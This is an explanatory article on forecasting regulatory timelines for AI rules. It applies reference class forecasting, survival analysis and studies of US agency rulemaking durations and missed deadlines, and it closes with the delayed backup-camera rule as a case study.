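# How Long AI Rules Take from Proposal to Enforcement: Forecasting from Past Rules

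## The forecasting method and the stages of a rule

Reference class forecasting estimates how long something will take, or what it will cost, from the record of similar past cases. Britain's transport department has used it for road and rail budgets since 2004. It can also help companies, lawyers and officials estimate when someone will first pay a fine under a draft artificial intelligence (AI) rule published today. The European Union, China and several US states already have binding rules on AI, and a new rule usually comes with official dates. A forecaster can take the answer from those dates, or can start with how long earlier technology rules took to reach a first fine before considering them.

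An inside-view forecast is based on the plan and details of the case, while an outside-view forecast is based on the record of similar cases. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across them.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) described the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take even when they remember missing earlier deadlines. Scientists and writers were notorious for it, and engineers made the same error when they estimated repair times for power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of the error, but people also make it when they are penalized for underestimating.

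Plans run late partly because many things can delay them. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If a plan faces ten independent obstacles, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening, it avoids them all only about 35% of the time. An AI rule faces obstacles such as a lawsuit, an election or a late technical standard. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because people adjust too little from the original date. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking how long similar projects usually take instead of listing the ways a plan might fail.

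They also suggested changing the unit of measurement. Development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost. Similarly, a privacy law and a car-safety regulation have little in common, but if each had an official deadline, we can compare by how much each missed it.

The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman, who recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a book excerpt in *McKinsey Quarterly*, that he gathered a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member wrote down how long the draft would still take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had needed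 less than seven years or more than ten. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the rest. The team carried on, the book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke, and claims only that the outside view gives a roughly correct estimate when the class of past cases is well chosen.

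### From a reference class to a forecast

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable. The second step is to build the distribution of outcomes in that class, showing how many projects overran by 10%, by 30% and by more. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution.

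The method was first used in practice in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the figures for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, instead applied the record of 46 earlier rail projects. Half of those had overrun by 40% or less, and four-fifths by 57% or less. Without having to predict what would go wrong, Arup could calculate that the budget needed to be £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller correction only where managers have evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did.

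The same arithmetic works for time. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a study for the British transport department, collected the schedules of 133 rail projects. The median overrun was 20%, and one project in five overran by more than 61%. A rail line with a five-year schedule therefore has an even chance of opening within six years and an 80% chance of opening within about eight.

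Flyvbjerg gives two reasons why estimates of cost and time come out too low. Promoters may be honestly optimistic, or they may deliberately understate the figures to win approval. Official dates for rules may be too early for both reasons; a minister can, for example, announce an early date to look decisive. An outside forecaster does not need to know which reason applies, because past overruns include the effects of both.

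None of this makes the timetable worthless. Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure had five steps, and the last three combine the two views. After settling on a class and its distribution, the forecaster makes an estimate from the details of the case, judges how well such estimates have tracked outcomes before (a correlation, written ρ, between 0 and 1), and pulls the estimate toward the class average by that measure:

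forecast = class average + ρ × (estimate for this case − class average)

Suppose rules of a given kind take five years on average, officials expect the new one to take two, and ρ is 0.4. The forecast is 5 + 0.4 × (2 − 5) = 3.8 years. If official dates had no connection with outcomes, ρ would be zero and the forecast would stay at five years. With ρ at 0.4, the forecast moves 40% of the way to the official estimate, but the range around it narrows by only about 8%. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range's width is the width for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.92 here.

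A forecast of this kind almost never predicts an exceptional case, such as a rule that an agency finishes in four months. An expert may object to this, but Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster with imperfect information can correctly predict a few exceptions only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional.

The method produced modest gains when Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam tested it on 52 real projects in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They asked 76 project managers which properties make two projects alike, sorted the projects into classes by up to six of those properties, and corrected each original estimate by the typical error in its class. In their preliminary results, the correction improved time forecasts by an average of 4.30 percentage points and cost forecasts by 2.58. Matching projects on more properties helped up to a point,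 with time forecasts improving by 2.24 points with one property, 6.89 with five and 6.56 with six. But when they also built the spread of past errors into the correction, time forecasts were 6.36 points worse than the uncorrected ones, probably because the correction made them too pessimistic.

Oxford Global Projects also reviewed other tests. Although the firm has a stake in the method, since it owns the database behind the British figures, it reports that the method beats its rivals only when the class is similar enough and large enough and the projects are big. A class of 20 to 30 past cases is sufficient, and the method works best when combined with estimates built up from the project's details. All of these tests concern construction and other projects. Rules differ in at least one important way, since opponents can sue to stop them. Binding AI rules are also so few and so recent that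 it is hard to choose a class for them.

### Five milestones

There are several possible start and end dates for measuring how long a rule takes. Five dates are enough for most purposes. The right-hand columns show dates for an invented rule.

| Milestone | What happens | Date | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | The government officially publishes a draft | March 2020 | 0 |
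| Adoption | The text becomes final and binding law | March 2022 | 2 |
| Application date | The duties begin to bind | March 2024 | 4 |
| Penalties possible | Authorities gain the power to punish breaches | September 2024 | 4.5 |
| First penalty | An authority issues the first fine or binding order | March 2026 | 6 |

In the United States, the formal proposal is usually a proposed rule, a draft that an agency publishes for public comment. Adoption is the publication of the final rule. US lawyers usually call the application date the compliance date. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it.

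How long the invented rule took depends on which stages are measured. It took two years from proposal to adoption, four from proposal to application and six from proposal to first penalty. It also took two years from application to first penalty, so two people could both say "two years" and mean different periods. This confusion can easily arise when comparing countries. Studies of US agencies tend to measure the time to a final rule, and anyone who compares that figure with the time an EU law took to apply will conclude, without good reason, that Europe is slow.

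Some rules lack a milestone. A US agency can issue an interim final rule, which is binding without a prior proposal, and take comments afterwards, so the count can only start at adoption. The count also excludes the months or years of drafting before a formal proposal, because drafting seldom has a clear public starting date.

The first penalty is the least predictable of the five stages. It depends on how many investigators an authority has, who complains, how long a case takes and whether companies obey. A rule that everyone obeys may never produce a fine. A long wait between application and first penalty is therefore weak evidence of failure, while a long wait between proposal and adoption nearly always means delay.

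### Pending rules and abandoned rules

Unlike a list of completed railways, a reference class for rules includes some that are unfinished and some that never will be finished. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died, and they handle it with a survival curve. For rules, the curve plots the share of proposals still unfinished after each length of time.

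This example follows ten invented rules from formal proposal to adoption. Six reach adoption, after 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 years. The government withdraws two, after 4 and 8 years. The other two are still pending after 5 and 10 years.

| Years since proposal | Event | Proposals followed until then | Still pending | Adopted | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adoption | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
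| 2 | Adoption | 9 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | Adoption | 8 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | Withdrawal | 7 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | Record ends, rule pending | 6 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 6 | Adoption | 5 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| 7 | Adoption | 4 | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| 8 | Withdrawal | 3 | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| 9 | Adoption | 2 | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | Record ends, rule pending | 1 | 12% | 66% | 22% |

The "still pending" column is the survival curve, usually calculated with the Kaplan–Meier method, whose formula appears in medical papers such as *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*. At each event, one multiplies the share still pending by one minus the number of events divided by the number of cases still under observation. In year six, one of five proposals reaches adoption, so the share falls from 60% to 60% × 4/5 = 48%. This drop is 12 points, compared with 10 for the earlier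 ones, because the five proposals now also represent the one whose record stopped at year five. Statisticians call that proposal censored. The method uses the fact that its duration is longer than five years, which is all that is known about it.

The shortcut of counting only finished rules gives too low an estimate. The six finished rules have a median duration of four and a half years, but on the full record, which includes pending rules, it takes until year seven for half of all proposals to be adopted. Slow rules are the most likely to be still pending, so dropping them removes the long durations. The bias is worst for recent subjects. Among rules proposed since the start of 2024, any finished by the end of 2026 took at most three years, however long rules usually take. Most AI rules are young enough for this to matter.

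Withdrawn proposals need different treatment from pending ones because a withdrawn proposal will not be adopted unless someone starts again with a new one. The medical tutorial *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* has a parallel case: a patient who leaves a study may develop cancer later, but one who has died cannot. A common mistake there is to treat the death as a gap in the record. Making the same mistake with the ten proposals, by treating the two withdrawals as pending, raises the estimated share adopted by year nine from 66% to 79%.

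Giving abandoned rules a very long duration doesn't fix this, because any number would be arbitrary. Abandonment and delay also have different causes. More staff may speed up a slow rule but will not revive one that a new government has dropped. So the forecast needs two parts, the chance that the rule arrives at all and the time it takes if it does. Fox's answer to Kahneman had both parts. The "seven to ten years" described only the 60% of teams that finished. If their finishing times were evenly spread, it would have taken about nine and a half years for half of all the teams that started to finish.

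Fox also compared teams at the same stage, and a survival curve allows the same adjustment. Of the ten invented proposals, 30% reach adoption within three years of publication. Of those still pending just after year four, 40% reach adoption within the next three years (24 of the remaining 60 percentage points). A forecast for a pending rule should start from the proposals that were still pending at the same age, not from all proposals.

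After a rule is adopted, a court can still cancel it, or a legislature can repeal or postpone it, before anyone pays a fine. Of the invented proposals, 66% are adopted by year nine. If one in five of those adopted rules could never be enforced for these reasons, an authority could impose penalties under only about 53% of all the proposals.

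## How long US agencies take to write a rule

Estimates of how long a US agency takes to produce an important rule range from 13 months to about four years. The estimates differ mostly because researchers start counting at different points and sample different rules. Anyone who uses one to forecast an AI rule needs to know which steps it covers.

### The steps

Federal agencies can issue binding rules only under a power that Congress has given them by statute, which may require a rule or merely permit one. An agency may decide to act because of the statute, a petition from an industry or its own plans. Staff then gather data, sketch options and ask managers to approve the project. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed agency officials, who said that this early work has no set length and is sometimes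 a major part of the whole process.

The agency next drafts the rule and a preamble explaining its reasons. It must also examine the rule's likely effects on small businesses and the paperwork it would create. For an "economically significant" rule, generally one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, most agencies must also weigh costs against benefits. Most of the large studies of how long rules take deal with rules of this size. Researchers often call these "major" rules, although the legal definitions of "major" and "economically significant" differ slightly.

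If the rule is economically significant, or important for another reason such as raising new legal or policy questions, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office. OIRA checks that the rule fits the law and the president's priorities, and coordinates comments from other departments. It generally has 90 days to finish its review. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), an annual survey from a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, reports that a review typically takes about two and a half months, based on official counts up to 2025. A few reviews take far longer. An article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions a worker-safety rule that was under review at OIRA for three years.

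The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invites comments. When the comment period closes, staff respond by changing the text or explaining their choices in the final document. They update the analysis where the changes require it and send the rule to OIRA for a second review. For economically significant rules, this second review took 47 or 48 days on average between 1999 and 2015, whether or not a president was about to leave office, according to *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

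Finally, the agency publishes the final rule. The *Regulation* article mentions gaps of more than six months between the end of White House review and publication. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, according to a guide to securities rules on the legal site JD Supra. The rule may apply much later if the agency gives companies time to prepare.

White House review seems to account for little of the time it takes to write a rule, though critics of slow rulemaking often blame it. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, compared average review times with average total times in five years between 2002 and 2012. For economically significant rules, the review took between 3% and 9% of the total, and 5.8% on average. The comparison was quick and covers only the formal review by the Office of Information and Regulatory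 Affairs (OIRA). Agencies may also spend months preparing for OIRA or talking to it informally, and there are no data on that. There is also no hard evidence on how much of the delay comes from technical difficulty, required procedures or politics.

### From statute to proposal

The political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee measured how long the Department of the Interior took to propose a rule after Congress gave it new power to write one. They matched almost 350 laws to the first proposed rule that used each law's new power. The median wait was just over a year when Congress gave a narrow command, saying that the department "shall" or "must" write a rule, but many years when Congress gave a broad permission, saying that it "may" (*How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?*, The Regulatory Review).

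After one year, the department had proposed rules for about half of the laws that required one, and after four years for about 60%. For laws that only permitted a rule, the shares were under 20% and around 25%. Four-fifths of the laws were of this second kind, and the department left many of them unused. A forecast for such a law therefore has to allow for the chance that the department never issues a rule.

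The wording may not cause the whole difference, because Congress probably writes "shall" when a rule is urgent, and the department might have hurried anyway. Haeder and Yackee also found that proposals came sooner when Congress held hearings before passing the law or wrote a deadline into it.

Other agencies may respond at a similar pace. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration started work on most rules within two years of an order from Congress or a recommendation from safety investigators. The proposals came later.

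An agency can also regulate AI under a power that Congress gave it decades ago. In that case, the date of the statute doesn't help predict the date of the rule, so the forecaster has to start counting later.

### From the start of work to the final rule

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to measure how long agencies take to write a rule, from the start of work to the final rule. It randomly chose 16 major or other significant rules finished between January 2006 and May 2008, two from each of eight offices in the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

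Among 16 rules, four from each agency, the SEC's took just over a year on average, the Department of Transportation's just over three years, the EPA's five and a half and the FDA's seven. With so few rules per agency, one slow rule can raise the average a lot, and the FDA's four included a rule on drug labels for physicians that took about 13 years. A rule's economic size explained little, since some smaller rules took nearly as long as major ones or longer. For most of the 16 rules, the agency spent at least as much time before the proposal as after it. The time from proposal to final rule ranged from about six months to nearly five years.

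The start dates are the agencies' best estimates. Staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before a project officially began, so four years may be an underestimate.

GAO also asked officials how long a typical rule takes. FDA officials said a straightforward rule may take three and a half to nearly four years, about half the average time for the four FDA rules in the sample. The difference may be because some of those four were not straightforward, but the low estimate also fits the planning fallacy. EPA officials declined to give an estimate because their rules varied too much.

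Researchers who want a larger sample need a public starting date, and most use the Unified Agenda, the government's list of rules in preparation. Public Citizen analyzed more than 20 years of the Agenda, and its press release *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average. Some agencies first publish an advance notice to tell the public they are considering a rule and ask for information. Economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. Rules that also needed a detailed study of effects on small businesses took 4.7 years. The advance notice may cause some of that delay, but as Legal Planet points out, agencies may also use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious. Either way, a forecaster can treat a notice as a sign of a slow rule.

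Public Citizen also reported that rules were taking longer. Those finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, and those finished in the first half of 2016 had taken 3.8. However, the average for a given year can jump when an agency finishes an old project. In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration completed a rule on silica dust that had taken more than 19 years. In a year with 36 economically significant rules, one rule that took this long raises the average by almost half a year.

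The *Regulation* article reports a much shorter time. It covers 361 economically significant rules that 71 agencies and parts of agencies issued from 2005 to 2014, and it measures the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda to its publication as a final rule. The median was 401 days, or about 13 months. Of these rules, 167 took less than a year and 40 took more than five years, including six that took more than ten. The EPA's air office typically needed two and a half years, and the agency that runs Medicare needed just over one year. The workplace safety regulator finished only four rules in the period, and they took an average of ten years.

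According to one paper, agencies can move fast when a president wants them to. Congress passed a health insurance law and a financial reform law in 2010, and by the end of 2012 agencies had issued 61 major final rules under them. An AI rule that the White House prioritizes might be similarly quick.

### The dispute over excluded rules

*On Midnight Regulation* (2016), from the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, criticized Public Citizen's method. It was responding to Public Citizen's report on rules issued at the end of a presidency, which used the same method as the study of delays. Public Citizen had started the count three months before a rule first appeared in the Unified Agenda, reasoning that work begins before the listing. It had also assumed that each edition came out on April 1 or October 1, but spring editions had appeared as late as July 3 and four autumn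 editions had come out in December. For a rule first listed in the spring 2013 edition, published in July, the count therefore began in January instead of April, three months before publication.

These choices add a few months at most to each rule, so they can't explain most of the gap between 13 months and 2.4 years. The American Action Forum's more serious complaint was that Public Citizen left out the fastest rules. Public Citizen dropped rules with negative lengths, which agencies had issued in final form more than three months before the rules first appeared in the Unified Agenda. The American Action Forum counted at least 22 rules since 2005 that were final before their first listing, and argued that leaving such rules out hides how quickly agencies can act.

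The effect of leaving out rules issued without a proposal depends on the agency. Removing 22 of them raised the median in the *Regulation* article only from 401 to 440 days. The American Action Forum found that removing 18 raised the average at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, from 197 to 376 days. These rules belong in an estimate of how fast an agency can act. But if the agency has already published a proposal, or has said that it will, Public Citizen was right to leave them out, because they belong to a different reference class.

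### From proposal to final rule

Legal scholars have argued since about 1990 that US rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that it has become slow and expensive because courts, presidents and Congress have each added demands. Most of them mainly blame the courts. Judges may examine an agency's reasoning closely, which is called "hard look" review, so agencies write long justifications in advance to protect their rules. If the scholars are right, agencies should be proposing fewer rules, abandoning more of them and taking longer to finish the rest.

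Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested these predictions on the Department of the Interior in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They collected 2,792 proposed rules that the department published between 1950 and 1990 and searched for the final rule that followed each one. They compared proposals made up to 1975 with later ones because the literature dates ossification to the mid-1970s. The department proposed over 50% more rules a year in the later period and finished nearly 88% of them, compared with nearly 89% in the earlier period.

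The later period was clearly worse only on speed. The Yackees drew survival curves, as described earlier, with publication of the final rule as the event. Before 1976, about 80% of rules were final within roughly 200 days of the proposal and 90% within a year. After 1975, about 40% were final within 200 days, 65% within a year and 90% within two years. Only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more.

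The curves leave out proposals that never became final, because agencies often abandon a proposal without announcing it, leaving no date to record. They therefore overstate the chance that a new proposal will be final by a given date. If 88% of proposals become final, the chance within a year falls from 65% to about 57%, and within two years from 90% to about 79%. That leaves about 43% of proposals not yet final after the first year, including abandoned ones, and about half of those become final in the second.

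Rules on contested subjects took longer. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the department, finished just under 60% of its endangered species rules within a year and about 85% within two years. It finished virtually all its other rules within a year. Endangered species rules can be politically charged and may depend on complex scientific evidence. An AI rule would probably resemble them more than the department's routine rules.

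The Yackees took their standard for slowness from the leading author of the ossification literature. That author had described one to two years from proposal to final rule as normal at the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, and five years as a symptom of ossification. Most Interior rules met the one-to-two-year standard even after 1975, so the Yackees concluded that the evidence for a serious problem was weak.

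The law professor Richard Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). Pierce, who was open about having long accepted the thesis, praised the Yackees' data but objected mainly that they started counting too late. Courts strike down a rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or left out important studies, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. Pierce cited research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 EPA rules, which found that the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. A high proportion of those rules kept changing for years after they were final, because of lawsuits and requests for reconsideration.

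Pierce then applied the EPA ratio to the Yackees' two years and concluded that most Interior rules had taken six to eight years in all. That estimate is too high, because two years is the time by which 90% of the rules were final, and the typical rule took around nine months. At the same ratio, a nine-month rule would have taken a bit under three years in all. Routine Interior rules also probably needed less preparation than limits on toxic air pollution.

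Pierce also objected that the Yackees' data mix the rules subject to ossification with thousands of uncontroversial ones. As Pierce defines it, ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes, about a hundred economically significant rules a year. This is the most important point for forecasting an AI rule, because a curve based on every rule a department issues will make a contested rule look faster than it is likely to be. Pierce conceded that studies of economically significant rules had so far covered only a handful of cases, and asked for a systematic one. The counts by Public Citizen and *Regulation* partly met that request, although neither covers all the work done before a rule's first listing.

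Pierce also disputed the dates, arguing that courts had begun slowing rules in the 1960s and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 had partly reversed this, which would make 1975 a poor dividing line. His objection matters for explaining the delays, but it doesn't change how long the later rules took, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

### Why the answers differ

| Source | Rules | Count starts at | Time to final rule |
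|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Start of work, as estimated by the agency | Mean just over 4 years |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters, cited by Pierce | 90 EPA rules | Start of work | Mean about 5.5 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, over 20 years | Three months before first listing | Mean 2.4 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 economically significant rules, 2005–2014 | First listing | Median 401 days |
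| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department rules of all sizes, proposed 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65% within 1 year, 90% within 2 |

Much of the spread in rulemaking times comes from where the count starts. For example, the Department of Energy proposed an energy efficiency rule for washing machines in October 2000 and published the final rule in January 2001. The rule took just over three months from the proposal, but the project began before 2000.

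The choice of agencies matters about as much. GAO gave equal weight to the quick SEC and the slow FDA. Without the SEC, its average would have been a little over five years. The *Regulation* sample covers every agency that issued large rules, including the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which is quick.

Public Citizen and *Regulation* studied the same kind of rules from nearly the same starting point, yet Public Citizen found a mean of 2.4 years and *Regulation* a median of 13 months. Most of this gap probably arises because a few very slow rules raise the mean but hardly affect the median. In the *Regulation* sample, 167 rules took less than a year, 154 took one to five years, 34 took five to ten, and six took more than ten. If the averages within these four groups were half a year, two and a half years, seven years and twelve years, the mean of all 361 rules would be about 2.2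 years, twice the median. Removing the 22 rules that were final before their listing, each counted as zero, would raise the mean to 2.3 years, and starting three months earlier, as Public Citizen did, would bring it to about 2.5. The group averages are guesses and the two studies cover different years, so the close match is partly luck, but the two results are compatible.

For forecasting, the median gives the date by which a rule has an even chance of being final, and the mean helps account for the slow cases. In the *Regulation* sample, about one rule in nine took more than five years.

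The right figure also depends on the rule's stage. If the agency has already published a proposal, the Interior curves fit best, and the endangered species rules may be the closer comparison. For a rule that has just appeared in the Unified Agenda, the figures from *Regulation* and Public Citizen are the closest match. If an agency has only announced that it is thinking about AI, the four years in GAO's sample or the five and a half at the EPA are more realistic, and many such ideas never reach a proposal. GAO's interviewees said that complex topics and new issues usually take longer, so an AI rule probably belongs in the slower half of any of these groups.

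### Rules since 2016

All of these studies stop by 2016, and there seems to be no comparable one for later years. FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, a page on a website that follows the *Federal Register*, gives a median of 168 days and a mean of 206 from proposal to final rule, based on 100 rules over the past 24 months. The sample is small, since agencies issued over 7,000 rules in the 29 months that GAO drew from. A 24-month window may also miss slow rules whose proposals are older. The figures are a little lower than the Interior Department's after 1975, but they are little help in estimating how long contested rules take.

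Liu's *Rulemakers’ Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* uses records of rules from 1999 to 2023. It measures the share of proposals that become final and whether an unexpected event, such as an extended comment period, delayed a rule, but not the total time a rule took. For now, forecasters have to use durations that are at least ten years old and check them against individual recent rules.

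## Official deadlines and the backup-camera rule

US agencies list target dates for their rules in the Unified Agenda, and Congress writes deadlines into some laws. Agencies miss most dates of both kinds, typically by a few months for Agenda dates and a year or more for deadlines from Congress. Forecasters can still use these dates by correcting for the usual delay, which researchers have measured.

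### Target dates in the Unified Agenda

An Agenda entry normally gives the month in which the agency expects to publish the proposed rule and the final rule. *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda* (Groseclose, 1994) compared these dates with what happened to 164 EPA rules under the Clean Air Act, using the seven Agenda editions from late 1989 to late 1992. The EPA called its dates "honest estimates". It missed 86% of its target dates for proposals, by almost five months on average. It missed 81% of its dates for final rules, by nearly four months on average, although half of those misses were 65 days or shorter.

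These figures cover only rules that the EPA published. Pending rules did worse. When a proposal appeared in a second or later edition, its target date had moved later 81% of the time, by an average of almost six months. Editions come out about six months apart, so across all pending proposals the target date moved later by an average of about four and a half months for every six that passed.

The EPA also dropped 35 of the 164 rules during the three years, withdrawing 26 and merging nine into other rules. Withdrawal was more common among rules without a proposal date in the Agenda. The EPA entered "00/00/00" instead of a proposal date for 21 rules and later withdrew nine of them (43%), compared with 16% of all the rules in the study.

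Eleven EPA rules went from first listing to final rule within the three-year study period. The EPA's first estimates implied an average of 215 days, but the rules took an average of 322, an overrun of 50%. Britain's rail projects had a median overrun of 20%. Rules that finish within three years are fairly quick, though, so the overrun for slower rules may be different.

Groseclose studied one EPA office more than 30 years ago, and there seems to be no newer measurement of the same kind. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reviewed the Agenda in 2015 and concluded that it predicted some actions reasonably well and others poorly. Some dates were wrong, some rules stayed on the list after work on them had ended, and agencies listed others as "long-term" when they were about to act on them.

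*Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (Nou and Stiglitz, 2016) found that about 70% of the rules proposed between 1983 and 2014 had not appeared in the Agenda beforehand. Most of those rules were probably minor. The paper cites a 2015 report by Curtis Copeland for ACUS, which checked 88 significant proposals from the first half of 2014 and found that the previous edition had listed 94% of them as upcoming. At independent agencies, such as the SEC, the figure was only seven out of 22. An independent agency may therefore be about to propose an AI rule even if it has none in the Agenda.

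An agency's target date can be a better guide than a base rate when a rule is close to completion. The time Interior Department rules took to go from proposal to final rule varied by well over a year, while the EPA's target dates were usually wrong by a few months. The EPA's figures make its dates look somewhat more accurate than they were, because they leave out unfinished rules and include estimates that the agency revised shortly before publication. Still, for a rule that an agency expects to finish within a year, the target date plus four months is a sensible first estimate.

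An agency's target date stops being a useful forecast when the agency keeps moving it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies to reconsider any rule that had stayed in the same stage for three consecutive editions of the Unified Agenda. A forecaster could use the same test to decide when to drop the target date and return to the base rate for rules of that age.

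### Deadlines set by Congress

Agencies often miss statutory deadlines, even though these are law and not just the agencies' own estimates. The most complete count is in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a 2015 study by Atherley for the R Street Institute, a think tank. It found 4,320 statutory deadlines in the Agenda for 1995 to 2014, of which 2,684 had enough information to check. Agencies met 47.4% of those 2,684. They met 46.0% of the deadlines that directly told an agency to write a particular rule, which is the kind a new AI law would probably contain.

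The true rate may be lower because Atherley gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was unclear and counted interim final rules as successes. The roughly 1,600 deadlines that lacked enough information may also include many rules that agencies never issued.

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that rules came out an average of 386 days past their deadlines, and significant rules 508 days, as quoted in Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025). Some rules are much later. The financial reform law of 2010 required more than 400 rules, and Wu notes that agencies had written only 224 by May 2023, not all of them final.

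The share of deadlines met varies by agency and by year. In Atherley's data, the EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines and the Department of Transportation about 40%. Agencies met over 70% of the deadlines that fell in 2000 but under 35% of those in 2011, when many deadlines from the 2010 health and finance laws came due. They also met a larger share in presidents' second terms than in their first, but the data cover only three presidents.

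Groseclose found little sign that deadlines speed up rules. The EPA missed 85% of its target dates for proposals that had statutory deadlines, almost the same as for all proposals. For final rules with deadlines, it missed 21 of 22 target dates, by an average of five and a half months. Gersen and O'Connell, with far more data, found that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) puts the gain at a few months.

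Both findings can be true, because a deadline can shorten the work and also lead the agency to publish an unrealistic date. An agency that lists a date after its deadline is announcing that it will break the law. Groseclose suspected that this was why the EPA kept listing dates near the deadline long after it could no longer meet them. Atherley cites a study by Stéphane Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee that similarly argues that agencies set over-optimistic targets when they face deadlines. A forecaster should therefore trust an Agenda date less if it falls just before a statutory deadline.

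Deadlines are better at predicting whether a rule will arrive than when. In Groseclose's study, the EPA withdrew outright two of the 72 rules with statutory deadlines and 24 of the 92 without them. This may be because Congress sets deadlines for the rules it cares about most, but a forecaster can use the pattern either way.

Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, explain missed deadlines as a management problem. An agency has more required rules than it can finish, so it chooses among them based on its capacity and whether a rule is politically feasible at the time. Bertelli and Doherty tested this idea on every rule with a statutory deadline that appeared in the Agenda between 1995 and 2012. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, studied rules from 1997 to 2014. They found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls Congress and the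 presidency, and that deadlines speed them up further in those periods. They attribute this to lawmakers wanting the rules finished before they lose power.

### The backup-camera rule

Drivers in the United States killed more than 200 people a year by reversing over someone they could not see, according to Transportation Department figures quoted by Public Citizen. Over half of the victims were children under five or adults 70 or older. In February 2008 President George W. Bush signed the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, named after a boy whose father had backed into him. The act gave the department three years to issue a rule improving the view behind new cars.

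The department's car-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first published an advance notice asking for information, which often means a rule will be slow. NHTSA published the proposed rule in the *Federal Register* on December 7, 2010, twelve weeks before the final rule was due. The proposal would have required cameras in all new light vehicles by 2014. NHTSA expected a camera to add $58 to $203 to the cost of a vehicle and the rule to save 95 to 112 lives a year (Automotive News, 2014).

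Twelve weeks was too short to turn a contested proposal into a final rule, and NHTSA missed the deadline. It moved the date to the end of 2011, then to February 29, 2012, then to the end of 2012, and finally to January 2, 2015.

In November 2011 the department sent a draft final rule to the White House budget office, where it stayed for 19 months, far past the usual 90-day limit, until the department withdrew it. White House review takes up only a small part of the time for most large rules, but here it took almost half of the period between proposal and final rule. The bill's supporters in Congress blamed the delay on White House resistance to the proposal, while the department later said it had needed more time for analysis. These explanations correspond to Bertelli and Doherty's two limits, and both may be partly right.

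On September 25, 2013, three safety groups and two parents who had backed into their own children sued, asking a federal appeals court to order the department to issue the rule within 90 days. Public Citizen, which represented them, announced the suit that day. The department told the court on December 20 that its delay was justified, and five days later it sent a new draft to the White House, according to a press release that Kids And Cars, one of the groups, issued before the court hearing.

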